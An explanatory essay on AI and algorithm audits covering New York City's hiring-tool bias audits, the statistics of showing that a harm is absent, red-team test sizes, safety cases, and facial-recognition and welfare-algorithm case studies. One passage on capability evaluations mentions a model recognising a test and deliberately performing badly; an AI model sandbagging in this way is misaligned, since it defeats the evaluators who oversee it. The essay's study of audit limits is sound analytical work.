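For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. The collection contains 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors. It covers about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but the law may not cover much of that software.

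In this collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure and the earlier 96% can both be right, because Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. A full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. This calculation is rough, because real ratios are not independent and the second collection includes later audits.

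All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Some may be due to chance, because the groups can be very small. In another of DCWP's sample audits, 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, for a ratio of 0.79. One more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

To limit this problem, the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But this often hides the results for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. In the 13 reports Wright and colleagues studied, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason.

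Auditors did not apply the city's formula uniformly. The formula cannot produce a ratio above 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 54% of audits, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

### How the data can hide a gap

Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. The tool also assessed 40 people whose sex nobody recorded, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Now suppose that 20 of them were men who all advanced, and 20 were women who did not:

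men's selection rate = 70 / 120 = 0.583

women's selection rate = 42 / 120 = 0.350

impact ratio for women = 0.350 / 0.583 = 0.60

The auditor would still publish 0.84 and note that the calculation left out 40 people. If instead all 20 women had advanced and none of the 20 men had, women would have had the higher selection rate.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. They calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question and none had advanced. The figure fell to 28% when they instead assumed that the missing people were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. Both figures describe possible effects of the missing data and do not estimate how many tools are biased.

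Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how many of the unidentified people advanced. In the example, if the auditor knew that 4 of the 40 had advanced and that half of the 40 were women, the ratio would be at least 0.78.

Pooled data can hide a gap even when every record is complete. The city allows several employers that use the same tool to share an audit. Suppose one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. The other employers together advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled selection rates are 500 / 1,000 for men and 480 / 1,000 for women, a ratio of 0.96. Every employer can publish that number, including the one whose own ratio is 0.60.

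Readers usually cannot tell how much of an employer's own data went into its audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different companies. They think the audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on the same calculations. The rules may well allow this, but a JetBlue applicant cannot tell from the company's audit how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

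When there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the city allows auditors to use test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool. DCWP sets no requirements for how auditors produce this data, and suggests using it when employers do not collect demographic data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In some, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores tend to produce ratios close to 1 however the real tool treats people.

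The audits can also miss disparities in tools that score applicants, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, while employers may set a much higher bar. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43, which the audit would not include.

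Some companies nevertheless made broad claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. These claims are audit-washing by the definition used here, because the audits could not support them.

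### The state audits the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper advises employers on such laws, so it has an interest in warning them about tougher enforcement.

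DCWP reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's complaint line. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls, and those calls never reached DCWP.

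The misdirected calls make it hard to draw conclusions from a lack of complaints. Wright and colleagues explain that enforcement of the law relies on complaints, and they knew of none to the department when they published their study. To complain, though, an applicant would have to know that an employer was using software the law covers, and then reach the right office.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints properly, train staff, and in some cases interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also expect stricter enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits, so they too have an interest in employers taking the law seriously.

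### A flawed idea or a flawed law?

One reading of this record is that compulsory audits become formalities. Employers decide whether the law covers them, hire the auditor, publish a table of results, and can keep using the tool whatever the results. Few applicants will see the table. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit and often found none. Even an applicant who found a poor ratio could not tell whether a human recruiter would be fairer, because the law does not require audits of recruiters.

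Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of the software until most companies considered their tools exempt. During the last round of public comments, campaigners asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to escape the law. Industry asked the city to keep the test, and the city did. If Groves and colleagues are right, better drafting is an unrealistic remedy, because the companies that weakened this law could try to weaken its replacement.

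The rival reading is that audit laws are a good idea, but New York wrote a bad one and barely enforced it. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book about hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an article by SHRM, a human resources association. She blamed the low compliance on the wide discretion the law gives employers, which other audit laws need not give. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones possible. Others said the audits had led some clients to document their systems and discuss how they used AI.

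The second reading fits the evidence better. Most of the failures stem from the rules or from how the city enforced them. For example, employers can decide whether the law applies to them, and there is no central register of audits. Compulsory audits can also produce unfavorable reports. Most of the platforms audited under the European Union's Digital Services Act received negative overall opinions, and even in New York, more than half of the audits in the larger collection contained a ratio that an employer would probably have preferred not to publish.

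But stricter enforcement alone would leave many of the audits uninformative. An employer can obey every rule and still publish a ratio based on other companies' applicants, or on a median score that it does not use to choose anyone. Enforcement could also reduce the number of audits. If inspectors began fining employers for missing audits, an employer could give the software's score the same weight as the interview, and the law would no longer require an audit.

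## Why is it easier to show a harm than to show that there is none?

ProPublica's examination of COMPAS was a harm-finding audit, which sets out to show that a specific harm occurs. A vendor that advertises a good impact ratio is using its audit as a certifying evaluation, whose result supports the claim that a harm is absent or acceptably rare. Both can use the same data and arithmetic, but the vendor's claim needs much stronger evidence. Audit-washing relies on this difference, because a weak test rarely detects harm and a company can present that result as favorable.

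### One case against every case

The journalists who tested Retorio's software with a bookshelf needed only one pair of videos to show that irrelevant details can affect a candidate's score. To show that nothing irrelevant affects it, someone would have to rule out effects from lamps, wallpaper, camera angles and every other irrelevant detail, including those nobody has thought to test.

Outsiders can also check a finding of harm more easily. Anyone with access to the software can submit the same two videos and compare the scores. If the gap reappears, it doesn't matter who paid for the first test or whether the testers disliked the company. Readers of a favorable report can rerun the auditor's tests too, but the same clean result wouldn't show whether the auditor ran the right tests. They have to trust the auditor's judgement on that, so the auditor's independence matters more when the report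 is favorable.

A single case proves only that a harm can happen. The company can reply that the harm is rare, and rebutting that claim takes a larger sample.

### What 300 clean tests leave open

If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, doctors can take about 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

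The rule follows from the chance of a clean result. A system that fails with probability p on each independent test will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/300, or 1%. A system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. If people then used it a million times, it would fail about 10,000 times. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests cannot show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, an auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

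*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from a model. The table gives the chance that a model with a known rate of harmful answers would produce none during a test.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
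| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur compared has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on it is good evidence against a harm that occurs once in 100 answers, but very weak evidence against one that occurs once in 10,000. Kaur suggests that developers who see no harmful answers also publish the upper limit on the rate of such answers, which is 0.57% for 520 clean prompts.

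The thoroughness of the tests matters as well as their number. When a study reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If an auditor's scoring program misses half of all failures, 300 tests with no detected failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 2%, not 1%.

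### Tests that do not resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. Tests of AI systems are often neither.

A chatbot might give harmful advice whenever someone writes to it in Welsh. If only one in 10,000 of the available test questions is in Welsh, an auditor who draws 300 questions at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failures and reporting an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. If a council in Wales then adopts the chatbot, and a fifth of the residents who use it write in Welsh, the failure rate there is 20%. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result puts no limit on failures in use.

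Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions people had asked chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This difference isn't necessarily a fault, because the sets are meant to imitate attackers and most people are not attacking the chatbot. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can easily check how well the sets imitate them.

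Tests stop being independent when their writers produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey researchers correct for this with a figure called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 prompts then provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

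### "No significant difference"

The same problem appears in bias audits when an auditor compares two groups and finds no statistically significant difference. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women over many thousands of applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor has records for only 50 men and 50 women, and uses the usual 5% significance test to check whether the gap in those records is larger than chance would plausibly produce if the tool treated both groups alike.

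On average, the tool will have selected 20 of these men and 15 of the women. That is nowhere near enough to count as significant. If it selected 20 men, the test would detect a difference only if it selected 10 women or fewer. The standard error, which measures how much the gap varies from sample to sample, shows why:

standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.095

To count as significant, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.19. The true gap is 0.10, and samples of this size will show a gap that large only about 18% of the time, so the auditor would miss the bias in more than four out of five audits.

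Statisticians call this 18% the test's power. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for planning an audit. By that formula, the auditor would need about 353 people in each group for 80% power. Comparing error rates can take more data. In the tutorial's example of a program that predicts incomes, an audit of the share of high earners it correctly identified needed about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of selection rates.

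New York's auditors avoid this problem because they publish the impact ratio whether or not it is statistically significant. But a ratio from so few people is also unreliable. With 50 people in each group, the women's ratio for this tool would be at least 0.8 about 40% of the time.

Medicine has a long record of treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. Its researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100, which left them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered important. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. The paper also cites 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after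 a heart attack. Only five found a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the value of one of these drugs because most of the trials had seemed to show no benefit.

Research on algorithms can also miss harm because its samples are too small. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that studies of bias in university software rarely test a model on more than 2,000 cases, and suggests that low statistical power may explain why some studies find bias where similar ones do not. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derives a threshold for audits that search for bias in a language model's internal workings. When an audit below that threshold finds no bias, nobody can tell whether the model has no detectable bias or the audit had too little data.

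### Who has to prove what?

An auditor running a significance test starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this with the burden of proof in law. If the auditor presumes that a hiring tool is fair, weak evidence of unfairness is not enough to reject that presumption, so the employer has a reason to share as little data as possible.

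New York's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the phrase makes little sense if the auditor presumes fairness, because a test can give significant evidence against that presumption but never for it.

An auditor can instead treat the tool as unfair until the data show that any gap is smaller than a stated tolerance. Small samples then make it harder for the vendor to pass. Suppose a tool really selects 35% of both men and women, and the vendor must show that the women's rate is no more than 10 percentage points below the men's. With 50 people in each group, this fair tool would pass only about 28% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the vendor would need records on about 280 people in each group.

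Cen and Alur think the right presumption depends on the context. Reversing the presumption gives a certificate a definite meaning and gives companies a reason to provide more data, though it doesn't make it possible to prove that a gap is exactly zero.

### Why failing a test does not prove inability

The asymmetry also appears when evaluators test whether an AI model can do something dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that such tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that completes a task is able to do it, but one that fails may still succeed with better instructions, more training or better tools.

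The main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, it exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. It then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The model itself had not changed, so anyone who took the first result as a measure of its ability would have badly underestimated it.

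Philosophers distinguish between having an ability (competence) and showing it on a given occasion (performance). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses this distinction to explain why a system that fails a test may still have the ability.

Few researchers now dispute that it is easier to show a harm than to show that there is none. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the argument from abilities to behaviour. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do, so most evaluations underestimate the worst case. Some developers have warned that their own tests could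 not rule out dangerous capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities. This is too strong for some purposes, as they partly acknowledge. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, its testers only have to be better than those people at bringing out its abilities. The developer can give testers a version without safety training and let them train it for the dangerous task. If the testers still fail, an amateur with the public version will probably fail too. This reasoning is weaker if the potential misuser is a government with skilled staff, or if attackers obtain the model itself and can retrain it as the testers did. It fails if the model recognises the test and deliberately performs badly.

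A failed attempt to find a dangerous ability in a model is better evidence that the ability is absent when the testers have shown that their method works. Kaur recommends trying the method first on a reference model known to have the ability. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of experts succeeds with 90% of the models that have the ability and wrongly reports success with 10% of those that lack it. If the team initially gives a new model a 50% chance of having the ability, a failed attempt lowers that probability to 10%. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them, and without that figure an outsider cannot tell how strong the evidence from a failed attempt is.

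### When people dispute a finding of harm

Audits that find harm can also be wrong. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference in a perfectly fair system. Retesting the difference on new data will usually expose such a false alarm. New data help less when people disagree about what counts as harm, as they did over COMPAS.

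ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which sold the software, replied that a given score meant about the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with that score went on to reoffend (a property statisticians call calibration).

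Both can be right. In this invented example, 200 defendants in each group receive a rating.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk defendants | 100, of whom 60 reoffend | 50, of whom 30 reoffend |
| Low-risk defendants | 100, of whom 20 reoffend | 150, of whom 30 reoffend |
| Defendants who do not reoffend | 120 | 140 |
| Share of these with a high-risk rating | 40 of 120 (33%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

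A high-risk rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, and a low-risk rating means a 20% chance, so the tool is calibrated. But among people who will not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in Group B to be rated high-risk, because 40% of Group A reoffend and only 30% of Group B do. In 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and others proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose high-risk rating means the same thing for each group cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for each.

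Another difficulty is that the records show whom the police arrested, not who committed a crime. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high.

Others can still check ProPublica's finding by recalculating the error rates, and anyone who thinks unequal error rates are unjust has good evidence of injustice. Recalculating can't settle whether error rates are the right measure, but that uncertainty doesn't make a certificate any safer to rely on. Northpointe could truthfully have certified COMPAS as calibrated, and a court could not have learned from the certificate who bore the errors.

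### When a clean result is strong evidence

If a harm is common, a modest test can provide good evidence that it is absent. Kaur considers an evaluator who wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14. Kaur says this outweighs the evidence from a single harmful answer, but the comparison is less striking than it sounds because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520. A single one would therefore also be evidence for the lower rate, though it would still prove that the harm occurs.

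Engineers can put an upper limit on the chance of much rarer failures when they know the conditions in which a system will operate. The computer that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain has a narrow job, and engineers can work out the situations in which it must act. They put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one in 1,000 emergencies, or 0.1%. If it passed every one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06%. In a study published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, researchers chose their tests in a similar way. They started from an analysis of the accidents in which a reactor's safety system would have to respond, then simulated the pressure, temperature and flow in each.

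Even in engineering, some requirements are too strict to test. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that measuring the reliability of software on which lives depend would take an impractical amount of testing. For example, to show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

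For this reason, engineers combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes this definition and traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It gives the example of aircraft engines, which are considered safe partly because planes do not crash in tests and partly because manufacturers can point to the decisions they made throughout development to reduce the risk. Tests of what happens when a bird hits a propeller are one of many steps.

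Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have also adopted safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concentrates on the "inability" argument, that a model cannot cause a particular harm. This argument depends heavily on failed attempts to make the model do something dangerous, so it needs the kind of evidence that is hardest to get. A developer can instead make a "control" argument, accepting that the model could cause harm but arguing that safeguards will prevent it. The developer must then show that the safeguards have no serious gap, which is also a claim of absence.

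Feakins and colleagues complain that much of this work begins after a model is finished and treats the model as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to say.

A hiring tool is more like the reactor's computer than a frontier model is. It does one job, and an employer may have a record of every applicant it has scored. With complete records, an auditor can calculate last year's impact ratio exactly. The result is a reasonable guide to next year if the employer keeps the same version of the tool and attracts similar applicants. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable record before release, and people will keep finding new uses for the model afterwards.

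## Have audits stopped AI systems or helped to keep them in use?

Owners of contested AI systems have responded to audits by repairing the systems and keeping them in use, and also by withdrawing them. At least one system has had both responses. Repair and continued use fit the argument that audits legitimate contested systems, while defenders of audits hope that a bad result will sometimes lead an owner to withdraw a system.

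### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing photo collections contained few dark-skinned women, so they built their own from pictures of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. The programs' error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

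The auditors, who had no contract with the companies, sent them the results in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each program classified worst and best.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
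|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions and narrowed their gaps, while Amazon's gap was almost as wide as IBM's had been the year before. This suggests that public naming prompted the improvements. But nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, and the named companies may have tuned their software to this test. The auditors had not released the photographs but had explained how to assemble the set. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the follow-up audit, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

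No company withdrew its product at this stage. The companies treated the audit as a list of faults to fix, as the legitimation argument predicts. The fixes also did some harm. To diversify its data, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photos without the consent of the people who had uploaded them.

### The pauses of 2020

The withdrawals came in June 2020, during the mass protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a federal law on the technology.

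Evidence from audits probably helps to explain why the companies gave up facial recognition and not something else that they sold to the police. Campaigners and politicians had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to Amazon and to federal agencies, and several cities had already restricted or banned the technology. In 2019 the standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on matching pairs of photographs, a task closer to police work than guessing someone's sex. It found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

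The audits don't explain the timing, because they had been public for months or years before the protests. The measured gap doesn't explain Microsoft's 2020 decision to stop selling either, because the company had almost closed its gap on the original test by 2018.

The pauses had mixed results. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2023, journalists at The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that included facial matching. IBM said this was consistent with its pledge because the system was not for mass surveillance. Other suppliers had made no such pledge, and British police bought facial recognition from companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Corsight.

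### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications in Amsterdam to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so a wrong flag can be distressing even if the person eventually receives the money. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the newsroom obtained the model and worked with the city to analyse it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, tells the wider story.

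The city tested its first model for bias in 2022. Lighthouse's figures show how much the result depended on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

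Engineers then reweighted the past cases used to train the model. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the other two groups. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

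That remark is unusually direct evidence that officials can take a passed bias test as permission to proceed. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, had also asked the city to abandon the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights and only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reweighting could not answer that objection. The city dropped some variables, including age, at the council's urging, but it kept the project. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer, among others, had approved it.

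In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. With so few applications, chance may explain some of this reversal. But the model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. De Koning and others wanted another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" continuing with a biased algorithm.

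Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city for much of this, because privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records. The city ran the journalists' tests and returned totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this too was a decision to use a biased process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always considered the existing caseworker system discriminatory.

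A favorable test helped to get Smart Check into use, and a later, unfavorable test helped to end that use. The favorable test used past applications, and the city's checks had no consequences for the people involved. The later test used new applications and also assessed whether the model did its job well.

Amazon stopped a biased system with much less publicity. According to a 2018 Reuters report, it had built an experimental tool to rate job applicants, using résumés mostly from men. By 2015 its staff had noticed that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They corrected this but could not rule out that the tool might discriminate in other ways. It also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. An internal test can evidently stop a system, but the public learned about this one only through the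 press.

### Live facial recognition in London

British police have used facial recognition throughout a series of audits. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test software from the Japanese company NEC, and the Home Office funded the work, which makes this a second-party audit. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers mingled with the crowds passing police cameras in London and Cardiff (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). The laboratory then used the software to compare the video with 178,000 photographs of other people, so any match with a volunteer was false.

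The table shows the results as the laboratory lowered the software's match threshold. The second column comes from runs in which the volunteers' photographs were on the watchlist. White volunteers made 45% of the walks past the cameras, Black volunteers 29% and Asian volunteers 26%.

| Threshold | Volunteers correctly recognised | Black people falsely matched | Asian people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
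|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 22 | 8 | 3 |

The racial imbalance was statistically significant at the two lowest settings but not at 0.60. Mansfield treated a difference as equitable if it was not statistically significant, and so called the system "equitable" at 0.60 and above.

Six people are too few to offer much reassurance. If false matches had fallen on white people in proportion to their share of the walks, the chance that none of the six was white would have been only about 3%. This calculation tests a pattern already noticed in the results, so it does not prove bias at 0.60. But the same pattern appears at the lower settings, and Mansfield warns that where false alerts are more frequent, they will probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people. A stronger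 defence of the 0.60 setting is that it produces few false alerts, roughly one for every 6,000 passers-by when the watchlist has 10,000 people.

Both forces reaffirmed their commitment to the technology after the results came out, Computer Weekly reported in 2023. In its 2025 annual report, the Met said the laboratory had found the system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the settings the force uses. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes this passage, in which the Met also said it had used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024.

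This was a fairly careful use of an audit. The Met named the settings, and the one it chose had produced no false matches in the test but missed more people on the watchlist. But the audit could not resolve the objections of people who want the police to stop scanning crowds, such as the Cambridge researchers who had joined calls for a ban. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reports that the government has since planned to increase the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales from ten to fifty. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, defended the technology by pointing to 1,700 arrests by the Met.

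### Essex borrows a result

Essex Police, which used software from the Israeli company Corsight, said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners pointed out that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. Scores from different programs are not comparable, so Essex was claiming assurance from an audit of a product it did not use.

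Two later tests of the Corsight system gave different results. The laboratory ran its 2022 recordings through the software, which recognised 89% of the people it should have, with no significant difference between ethnic groups. Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past the cameras in Essex, and the software recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the researchers also found the software significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than others on it.

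Essex stopped using the system after August 2025, before either report was published. It attributed the pause to early findings, not to its critics. If it had relied only on the laboratory's test, it could have cited a clean result.

### A bad result for the national database

British police also search the Police National Database for faces that resemble a suspect's. In a test commissioned by the Home Office, the National Physical Laboratory searched for people who were not in the database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). At a threshold of 0.8, the Cognitec software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. A false match could make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches, but it missed about 8% of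 the people who were in the database, compared with 1% at 0.8.

The laboratory first found the problem in 2024, but the results became public only in December 2025. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said that forces had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards" and that if nobody had been harmed, this was "more by luck than design".

The government promised a fix in response. The Home Office told reporters that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Officials wrote in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that the police were "confident" that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias. DIGIT reported that the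 policing minister, Sarah Jones, called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching".

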